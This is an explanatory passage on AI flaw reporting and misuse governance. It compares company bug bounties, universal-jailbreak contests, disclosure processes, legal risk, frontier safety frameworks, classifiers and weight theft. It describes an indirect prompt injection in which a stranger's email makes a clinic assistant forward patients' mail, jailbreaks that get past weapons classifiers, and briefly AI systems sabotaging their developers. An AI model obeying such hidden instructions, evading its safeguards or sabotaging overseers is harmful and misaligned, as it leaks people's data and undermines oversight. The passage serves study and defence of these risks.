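Microsoft rates prompt injection by its effect on security. The rating is Critical, the highest, if an attacker can take another user's data without any action by that user, and Important if the victim has to do something first, such as click a link. The mailbox case would be rated Critical or Important, depending on whether the receptionist's request for a summary counts as an action.

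Microsoft lists content problems separately and gives them no severity rating, deciding only whether each one is in scope for investigation. The list includes CBRN information that is not readily available to the public and "inappropriate language", which covers slurs. Microsoft considers the depth of the answer and the availability of the information when it decides on scope, so a detailed pathogen protocol is more likely to be investigated than a slur. But if both are in scope, the published scheme does not rank one above the other. The wrong dose has no obvious place on the list, because the entry for false content requires an intent to deceive.

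The criteria Google published in 2023 depend largely on who is affected. A prompt injection is in scope if the victim cannot see it and it changes the victim's account or assets. Google does not accept reports of rule-breaking, misleading or false output generated "in your own session". That excludes the slur and also the wrong dose, because Google includes hallucinations and factual errors in this category. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude harmful answers already available online.

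In October 2025, Google opened a separate bounty programme for AI. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope. The programme still pays for attacks that leak sensitive data or change a victim's account, whatever technique the attacker uses. Particle News reports that Google's examples of qualifying attacks include an indirect prompt injection that summarises a victim's emails and sends the summary to the attacker. A leak of sensitive data can earn up to $15,000. The top base reward is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000.

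OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities. In March 2026 the company added a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The new programme accepts attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent, so OpenAI would treat the mailbox case as a safety issue, whereas Microsoft would treat it as a security issue. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI lists rude language and easily searchable information as examples of results it will not pay for. It may reward other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Someone reporting the wrong-dose case could argue that it qualifies, because software could hold every message that mentions a dose until a clinician approves it.

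OpenAI also requires a hijack to work at least half the time. This helps staff confirm a report, but the threshold is high for an attack that can be repeated. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, yet an attacker who sends it seven times has a 52 per cent chance of getting access to the mailbox if the attempts are independent.

Anthropic limits its main bounty to vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. Its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Anthropic asks people to report these to a separate email address, with enough detail to replicate the problem. Reports of the slur, the pathogen and the wrong dose would go there. The mailbox case is harder to classify because the policy does not mention prompt injection. If the hidden instruction got past a permission check in Anthropic's software, the researcher could report a flaw in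 the code. If the software worked as designed and the model followed the stranger's instruction, Anthropic could treat the failure as a model response, which is out of scope.

| Report | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slur | Content list, no severity rating | Out of scope; feedback tool in the product | Out of scope | Out of scope; separate email address |
| The forwarded mailbox | Critical or Important | In scope because of the data leak | Safety programme, if it works at least half the time | In scope if the code is at fault, otherwise unclear |
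| The pathogen | Content list, no severity rating | Out of scope; feedback tool in the product | Out of scope; private biology programme | Out of scope; separate email address |
| The wrong dose | No clear category | Out of scope; feedback tool in the product | Case by case at best | Out of scope; separate email address |

### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it said that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", as The Verge Today reported. It explained that they are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly. By contrast, an update removed the weakness in the outdated video software that Microsoft's red team found. A provider can train a model to refuse the exact wording that produced the slur, but the employee can rephrase his request again, and the extra training may change how the model answers other people.

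A provider also learns little from a single bad output. Cattell and colleagues compare it to one email that a spam filter misses, which the vendor may only add to the next round of training data. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way around the filter. By the same reasoning, a provider can learn more about slurs by looking for trends in thousands of user complaints than by paying for one example. Google's feedback tools suit this because they record the model used and the context of the conversation. A bounty, as Google describes it, is instead meant to give individual researchers timely rewards.

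Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* treats a manipulated response as out of scope if only the attacker sees it. Microsoft asks researchers to report such cases through the product's ordinary feedback channels, as they would other non-security bugs.

These are good reasons not to pay for slurs, and the mass-produced jailbreaks at DEF CON 32 are another. But they are much weaker for the pathogen instructions. Even if only the person who extracts the instructions sees them, other people would die if he used them. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are unacceptable even once, so a provider shouldn't wait for a trend before acting.

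### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Companies pay for some jailbreaks under special programmes. They mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which consistently get past a model's safeguards across a wide range of topics. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* (August 2024) said a jailbreak would count as universal if it got the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, although Anthropic's announcement mentions an earlier invite-only programme that already paid for such findings.

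Anthropic ran another programme in May 2025 to test unreleased classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous conversations, in this case about CBRN weapons. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in July with ten questions on biological and chemical safety. The first person to get answers to all ten from a clean chat with a single prompt would win $25,000. The first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000, because a method that needs a new prompt for each question is less dangerous than one that works on all of them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept these prizes and also required the winning prompt not to trigger moderation. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward.

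| Start | Company | What participants test | Top reward | Who may take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards in high-risk areas such as CBRN and cybersecurity | $15,000 | Invited researchers |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unreleased CBRN classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $25,000 | Invited researchers |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
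| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | $25,000 | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | $50,000 | Approved applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement |

These programmes partly address the objection that jailbreaks do not suit a bounty. The organisers set fixed questions and a pass mark, so they can tell whether somebody has won, and they pay for a method rather than a single bad answer.

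Anthropic says it limits participation so that it can give timely feedback. Vetting participants is also safer, because an open contest would encourage strangers to extract weapons information, and a real attacker could claim to be competing. However, OpenAI's 2025 confidentiality agreements covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A universal jailbreak may also work on a competitor's model, and the winner might not be free to warn that company. Anthropic is more open in its policy for ordinary software flaws, where it promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities elsewhere.

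### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how one jailbreak report led to the suspension of two models. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

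Anthropic then found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The company had therefore produced a fix for a specific jailbreak in less than three weeks, which weakens the argument that such reports do not lead to discrete fixes.

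The episode also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In its early version, Anthropic rates cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers add up scores for four things:

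- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, it is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious. The same output today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

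Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from a scale that would probably give Amazon's finding a low score. Still, the comparison with existing tools is sound, because it estimates what the model adds to an attacker's abilities. The draft scale covers only cyber jailbreaks so far, but a similar one for biology would separate the pathogen from a textbook answer by severity, which Microsoft's content list does not do.

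Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and announced a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock. It created this dedicated route for one serious kind of jailbreak less than two months after its May policy sent all jailbreaks to a separate address.

### Low rewards and missing channels

The choice of programme can affect how much a researcher earns. Quinn reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, while its security programme offered up to $100,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a further increase in security rewards that November. If a researcher obtained the clinic's mail through a hidden instruction, the report would normally belong in the safety programme. If the researcher obtained the same mail through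 a fault in OpenAI's access controls, the patients' loss would be identical, but the report would belong in the security programme, which has a much higher maximum.

OpenAI's two teams can pass reports to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong form doesn't have to start again. This only helps if one of the teams considers the report its responsibility. Both teams could reject a report about the wrong dose, since nobody has broken into anything and OpenAI might see it as an ordinary model error.

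The pathogen example shows a more serious gap. A biologist who discovers by accident that a model gives useful weapons advice cannot count on a reward from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic without first joining a private programme. She can still fill in a feedback form or send an email, but she would be less sure of a response than someone who found a minor software bug. Companies could keep their contests private and still promise to review serious findings from people who were not invited, and perhaps pay for them. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in May 2025, when it began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on public platforms such as social media.

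Some organisations outside the laboratories also pay for jailbreaks. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for methods that work on leading companies' models. Mozilla's bounty platform for AI flaws, 0DIN, passes reports to the affected companies.

Even researchers who don't want a bounty may struggle to find where to report a flaw. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about existing reporting options, and developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason people post jailbreaks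 on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Smaller companies may have no reporting channel. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found 96 AI companies with no vulnerability disclosure mechanism.

### Coordinated disclosure for AI flaws

In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a vulnerability usually tells the vendor privately, gives it time to prepare a fix, and then publishes the details, a process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. If several vendors have the same weakness, a coordination centre can contact them all. Cattell and colleagues proposed a similar process for AI, called coordinated flaw disclosure. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design, so a reporter does not have to show a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

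The process needs changes because models differ from ordinary programs. A model may give a bad answer on one attempt and a good one on the next. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also replace it without telling anyone, and outsiders can then no longer reproduce the problem. Cattell and colleagues therefore want automated checks of each report, and longer model cards that state what the model should and should not do. If many people start using a model for something its makers did not foresee, that use could become part of the official scope. An independent panel would settle disputes, because a vendor could reject a valid report on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check, and a reporter could submit a collection of alarming examples that reveals no real flaw.

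The wrong dose would count as a flaw if the clinic's model card said that the assistant handles only appointments and general questions. The friendly reply to the patient with chest pain is harder to report, because the assistant did what its makers intended. Longpre and colleagues use a broader definition, which includes conditions that allow an implicit safety or security policy to be violated. That definition could cover the reply, since a clinic surely has an implicit policy against making a patient with a possible heart attack wait until Thursday.

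The DEF CON 32 contest tested this idea by offering prizes for reports against OLMo's model card. In *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, one of the contest's organisers later concluded that the method does not scale. A report may show that the model is faulty, that a test missed an important case or that the card needs rewriting, and individual companies would find it onerous to work out which by hand. The organiser proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, each with its own tests. Companies would choose the ones they want their models to support, and researchers could earn bounties for finding gaps in the tests.

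Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to make the reporting itself easier. A reporter fills in one form, and the system can send it to several developers, public agencies and databases. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

| Report | Has it already caused harm? | Could someone with bad intent use it? | Does it involve child sexual abuse material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slur | Perhaps | Yes | No |
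| The forwarded mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| The pathogen | Not yet | Yes | No |
| The wrong dose | Yes, if the patient took it | Probably not | No |

FLARE-AI includes the third question because possessing or submitting such material can be a crime, even as evidence. It directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report. The other two questions let a reporter classify the wrong dose properly, which most of the companies' bounty rules do not. But those two questions do not distinguish the pathogen from a slur that hurt nobody, so the later questions about the type of harm have to do that.

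Sharing is useful for a flaw like the mailbox one, since other companies' assistants may obey the same hidden instruction. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests that companies and agencies subscribe to labels, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. Sharing a working method of obtaining pathogen instructions is riskier, because every additional recipient could leak it. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Their system does not store reports, and the reporter chooses who receives each one. They tested early prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

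### Jailbreaking and US computer crime law

A researcher who looks for flaws without permission may also worry about being sued or prosecuted. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), allows criminal charges and civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In 2020, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* warned that testing a system in a way its terms of service prohibited might violate the CFAA. Courts in different parts of the country disagreed on this point, and the severe penalties could discourage research.

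The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) explains that people with some access to a computer system do not become liable under the Act just because they use that access in ways the owner dislikes. This helps the employee who obtained the slur, since he used an account he was entitled to use. But the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as limits on access, and it is still unsettled how the CFAA applies to adversarial attacks on AI.

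*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that it would be "a stretch" to treat jailbreaking as hacking. The user phrases a question so that the model answers it against its maker's wishes, without faking a password or getting around a restriction in the code. Using the answer to break into someone else's website might well violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but the crime would be the break-in, not the conversation with the model.

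This reasoning protects someone much less if he tests the mailbox attack on the real clinic, because the hidden instruction would make the assistant send him other people's mail, which he has no right to see. A careful researcher would set up a test mailbox with invented messages. Anthropic's rules also forbid attacks on other people's accounts.

A company whose terms prohibit attempts to get around safeguards could sue a researcher for breach of contract, even if jailbreaking is not hacking. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow their research rules. Anthropic makes this promise to researchers who look for vulnerabilities in good faith, but it reserves the right to decide who qualifies. It also excludes jailbreaks from its bounty but invites people to report them by email, so researchers cannot be sure that the promise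 covers the work of finding them.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue people for safety research, with protection based on how researchers behave rather than who they are. Such a promise would have helped the uninvited biologist, but it would not stop the government from prosecuting. For research into whether models will generate illegal content, the paper therefore also recommends clear government guidelines and, where appropriate, official safe harbours.

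## Catastrophic misuse: thresholds, safeguards and protection of model weights

Companies that build the most capable models plan for dangers like the pathogen in a document usually called a frontier safety framework. It covers a few outcomes that could kill very large numbers of people or destabilise whole societies. The usage policy that every customer accepts is a separate document, with rules on a wide range of misuse, including harassment and fraud.

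Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, treats capability thresholds, safeguards and security separately. A capability threshold describes what a model could help someone do without safeguards. Safeguards limit what users can get from the model. Security protects the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own computers.

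A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic says the developer of such a model should make a strong case that it will not make individuals or small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. To make that case, the developer would probably need restrictions that are hard to jailbreak and precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of software updates.

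The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Such a team can also afford better hackers, so the policy calls for stronger safeguards and for security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level should be able to stop most routine operations by leading state hackers.

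OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew the same distinctions in the versions of their frameworks that they published in 2025:

| Company and version | Threshold for severe harm | Limits on users | Protection of weights | Ordinary rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic training | Classifiers, monitoring, vetted access | Controls against opportunistic theft, with RAND's fourth level recommended at higher thresholds | Usage Policy |
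| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" capability, such as meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological threat | Safeguards against malicious users before release | Security controls before release | Usage Policies |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A "critical capability level" | A written case that the risk is acceptable, before general release | A recommended RAND level for each threshold | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy |

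Crossing a threshold has fewer automatic consequences at Anthropic than it once did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. That worry is reasonable, but the policy leaves Anthropic free to release a model without all the protection it recommends.

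### What belongs in the usage policy

Anthropic's framework explicitly leaves concerns other than catastrophe to the Usage Policy and to research on social effects. The clinic's four reports, together with a theft of the weights, divide between the two documents like this:

| Case | Usage policy | Frontier framework |
|---|---|---|
| The slur | Decides whether the content is acceptable | Does not apply |
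| The pathogen | Forbids the request | Sets how hard the ban must be to get around |
| The forwarded mailbox | Does not bind the stranger, who is not a customer | Does not cover the loss of one clinic's mail |
| The wrong dose | Can set conditions for medical uses | Does not apply |
| Stolen weights | Has no hold on a thief who runs the model elsewhere | Sets the level of security |

Only the pathogen falls under both the usage policy and the framework. The policy contains the rule, and the framework is for assessing whether a determined person could break it often enough to matter.

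Anthropic's framework also groups misuse with a different danger under the heading of "catastrophic risk". Besides weapons, its thresholds cover AI systems that could sabotage the work of an AI company or a government, "either deliberately or inadvertently", even if no user has bad intentions. The protections against sabotage include code review and monitoring inside the company, which would not stop an outsider from getting a model's help with a pathogen. The shared heading does little harm because the framework gives the two dangers separate rows and separate remedies.

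Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a similar division. It covers tests for biological weapons under the Responsible Scaling Policy, tests of requests that touch on the Usage Policy under "safeguards and harmlessness", prompt injection under "agentic safety", and hacking in its own chapter.

### From a capability test to a blocked answer

For the pathogen, the process starts with a test of the model's abilities. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with automated tests and exercises run by people. The more advanced automated tests required the model to design RNA sequences and make predictions about a virus's protein shell. The company concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. It held that judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1 the same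 biology safeguards as Fable 5.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the first safeguards of this kind worked, and Anthropic promises in its current policy to maintain or improve them. They are based on a threat model in which Anthropic expects a person without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months before he can build a weapon. He would therefore need a universal jailbreak that leaves the answers accurate and detailed.

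The defences follow from that expectation. Classifiers check what the user sends and what the model writes, and block information needed for the weapons in question. Slower, more powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards, when no user is waiting for a reply, to find jailbreaks that got through. Outside contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreak methods. When they or the classifiers find one, Anthropic can often adjust its defences within one to ten days, although a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to fix.

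Anthropic can exempt customers who need the blocked answers for legitimate work. Its staff vet these customers by hand, checking whether the organisation is genuine, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects its own information, since a thief with an approved laboratory's access key could use its exemption. Anthropic's contractors also look for such keys on sale.

Suppose the man who wants the pathogen finds a wording that gets him one useful answer. If the later check catches it, Anthropic can close the gap within days, while he still has dozens of questions to ask. Each new wording takes him more time and gives the company another chance to notice him.

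This defence is much weaker against somebody who gets a complete plan in one afternoon and carries it out alone. Anthropic provisionally left such attackers out of its main analysis because it thought they would gain less than people with months of advice, though it said it was not confident about this. The assumption has probably become less reliable since 2025, because newer models can finish in one long task what used to take many exchanges.

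### Polite requests for dangerous help

A filter for offensive language would have been a poor basis for any of this. It looks for insults, sexual material and hostile tone, and a person who wants laboratory help has no reason to use them. The two kinds of filter can disagree on almost every message:

| Message | Filter for offensive language | Filter for help with weapons |
|---|---|---|
| A patient swears about a cancelled appointment | Blocks | Passes |
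| A historian quotes a racist wartime poster and asks who printed it | May block | Passes |
| A stranger politely asks how to grow more of a dangerous pathogen | Passes | Blocks |
| A vaccine researcher politely asks the same question | Passes | Blocks, unless the researcher has vetted access |

Making the offensive-language filter stricter or looser would change how many patients and historians it blocks, but neither would stop the stranger, because the filter measures something unrelated to the danger.

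A stranger and a vaccine researcher may type identical words, so a weapons filter that checks only the text has to block both or neither. With vetted access, the provider knows who is asking, so vetted access should be treated as a safeguard alongside classifiers and not only as a service to large customers.

Even narrow filters catch many harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed questions on certain risky topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company had tuned these safeguards conservatively, and they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Because real attackers are rare, even a low trigger rate can affect mostly harmless users. If the safeguards triggered in 4,000 of 100,000 sessions and one of those sessions belonged to a would-be poisoner, they would have interrupted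 3,999 sessions of people with no such plan.

Two months later, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Until then, the extra blocks had hindered biologists. Anthropic continued to bar virology and toxicology work that could serve either medicine or weapons, so a doctor with a question about a poisoned patient might still be blocked.

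### One model behind Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's release of 9 November 2026 shows that models with the same capabilities can have different safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, at the same price. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to anyone. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes.

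The claim "the model is safe" therefore has no clear meaning here. A capability test applies to both Fable and Mythos because they share the same weights. A jailbreak test of Fable measures the filters around the model. For Mythos, much of the protection comes from restricting who gets an account, and a biologist who leaves a password on a shared computer could undo that protection without any jailbreak.

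In the spring, Anthropic at first let only a small group of organisations use a Mythos-level model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that a public version, Fable, followed in less than three months. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* pointed out that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too great a cyber risk for public release, so if users could easily jailbreak Fable, the public would in effect have the restricted model. The US government imposed export controls that June out of much the same fear, after a jailbreak report from Amazon.

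On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". A filter that is good enough for one model may be too weak for its successor, because jailbreaking a more capable model gives an attacker more help.

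Amodei also announced a six-week delay to another model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. This delay is easy to confuse with the release pause, but the pause keeps finished models from the public, while the delay makes a new model arrive later. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

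### Rescorla's doubts about preventing misuse

Rescorla thinks all this effort cannot stop the people it is most important to stop, and writes in the July 2026 draft that "it is not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users". Part of the argument concerns hosted models, which run on the provider's own computers. Requests and answers can take any form, so no program can check them completely, and a model that refuses a request today may comply with an identical one tomorrow. Rescorla calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and does not expect the arms race with jailbreakers to end soon.

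Open-weight models make the problem much harder. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. Refusal training remains because it is part of the weights, but further training can reverse it with little loss of ability, and people have published uncensored versions of popular models. Developers cannot recall a model after publication, so one that resists such changes today may not resist better techniques later.

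Rescorla concludes that policy should concentrate on what happens after AI is misused. For biological and chemical weapons, that means restricting the ingredients, monitoring who tries to buy them, and checking the orders that laboratories receive for synthetic material. For cyberattacks, it means first fixing the software in hospitals, power stations and water systems, as well as widely used open-source programs that no large company maintains. AI can help, for instance by rewriting old code in languages that rule out common errors.

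The evidence is strongest for hacking, where researchers have shown that open models have abilities similar to those of the leading closed ones. It is more mixed for weapons. Rescorla cites an experiment in which two physicists with PhDs designed a plausible nuclear weapon from published literature. The hard part of building such a weapon is getting the nuclear material, so a chatbot that refuses to help with the design protects nobody. But the draft also notes that the ingredients for chemical and biological weapons are often easy to get, that the laboratory technique is difficult, and that some models already beat experts on questions about it. Withholding advice in those fields could make a real difference.

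### What the safeguards cost an attacker

Laboratories do not generally promise to stop every attacker. Anthropic interpreted its 2025 standard as a duty to put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm, and rejected the reading that its safeguards had to work every time. Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether anyone can misuse a system to build a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". That is true of a model behind a company's own filters, but it does not account for an attacker who uses another developer's model.

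The best evidence that safeguards make misuse take more effort comes from a public contest. Anthropic asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model with an early version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after answering seven questions, they spent at least three more hours on the last.

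The successful jailbreaks also produced worse answers than an unguarded model. Graders gave points for specific correct details, and the jailbreaks averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, against 7.0 for the unguarded model, though they scored slightly higher on one question. Part of the gap probably arose because participants moved on as soon as they reached a pass mark. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a jailbreak that drew out comparable detail on most questions.

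Anthropic acknowledges that these results have limits. The classifiers in the finished product were smaller than those in the contest and had to raise fewer false alarms, and attackers learn over time. Participants also received feedback from a grader, including at least 40 rounds on the sixth question. A real poisoner would have no such help and might not know which answers were wrong. But if even one of the four successful participants publishes the method, everyone else can skip the 50 hours. Much of the protection therefore depends on finding published jailbreaks quickly and blocking them.

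The delay that safeguards provide is useful only if someone uses it to prepare. Rescorla puts the historical gap between the best Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, and the best closed models at around six months to a year. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that Anthropic guards well in November 2026 could be available for download by the following autumn. The delay has already done some good in cybersecurity, where Mozilla used early access to a Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Biological defences take longer, since a country cannot protect its population against a new disease in a few months.

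The two sides also have different attackers in mind. Anthropic's lower threshold is about people with an undergraduate degree, who may be unable to find a jailbreak or retrain an open model themselves, while Rescorla's claim is about sophisticated users. Both can be right, in which case they disagree only about how soon an unskilled person can download a model that helps as much as Fable would without its filters.

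Anthropic's way of measuring harm makes that question easy to overlook. The 2025 report compared the help a model gives attackers with the tools they had in 2023, and the current policy suggests the same comparison for novel weapons. With that baseline, a model counts as dangerous even if a free rival gives identical help. This stops companies from using each other's models as an excuse, but it overstates how much harm one company's filter prevents. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks instead uses the tools available now, which is a better baseline for judging a filter's effect. A government deciding whether to spend more money on chatbot filters or on screening laboratory orders would need the same present-day comparison for biology.

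### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use the model as they would an open one. The company's classifiers run only on its own servers, its monitoring team can't see what the thief does, and there is no account to suspend. The thief can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Pausing a release doesn't protect against this, because the finished weights already exist.

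The theft of the weights is a security failure, because someone has copied a confidential asset without authority. The usual defences apply, namely access control, monitoring and hardware. But the company's own loss may be the smaller part of the harm. Rescorla puts the cost of training a model in the tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. A security team that rated the theft by that figure would treat a model that can help create a pandemic like any other expensive trade secret. The team also needs the threshold, which shows what a thief could do with the model.

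Anthropic's 2025 report lists jailbreaks, abuse of vetted accounts and theft of model weights among the ways an attacker might get sustained help with a weapon. The misuse team therefore has to rely on another team's work. At the policy's highest threshold, for AI that can largely automate research, Anthropic recommends controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. An insider at that point might not need to steal anything, because a company's internal tools are often less restricted than its public product.

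For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first. The top ten also included two ways to protect weights with hardware. One is a tamper-resistant module built to hold them. The other is confidential computing, which protects weights while the model is running. A company can encrypt stored weights, but the processor has to read them unencrypted to run the model. Confidential computing uses special chips that do this in a sealed area that other software on the machine cannot inspect.

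Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits to AI laboratories. They disclose that interest, which is more relevant to their calls for audits than to the hardware proposals. Rescorla warns that most commercial confidential computing systems for proving what runs inside a sealed area fail against an attacker with physical access to the machine, and a state might well place somebody in a data centre.

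Attackers can also copy much of a model's ability without touching its weights. In distillation, they send a model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic reported more than three million such exchanges by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That is few compared with the more than two billion queries a day that OpenAI was reportedly serving in 2025, so a provider can easily miss the pattern. Distillation looks like a breach of the usage policy because the attackers behave like customers, but they are taking the asset that the security team protects. Misuse classifiers may help by keeping weapons information out of the answers, but they cannot control what the attackers' own model later tells its users.

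## Incident reporting: which events count and who is told

A flaw report about the clinic's assistant would describe how a stranger's email can make it forward the mailbox. An incident report would record that this happened on a certain date and that patients' letters got out. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't, for example if the assistant obeyed the stranger but the mail bounced because he had mistyped his address.

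A flaw lasts until someone fixes it, so a report of one has to reach an engineer. An incident has victims, who may need a warning or a doctor even after the engineer has fixed the flaw. People easily ignore a near miss because nobody was hurt, but it can reveal as much about the cause as an incident would. One flaw can lead to many incidents, and some incidents, such as a wrong dose that harms a patient, may happen without anyone finding a distinct flaw behind them.

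### What a CVE record needs

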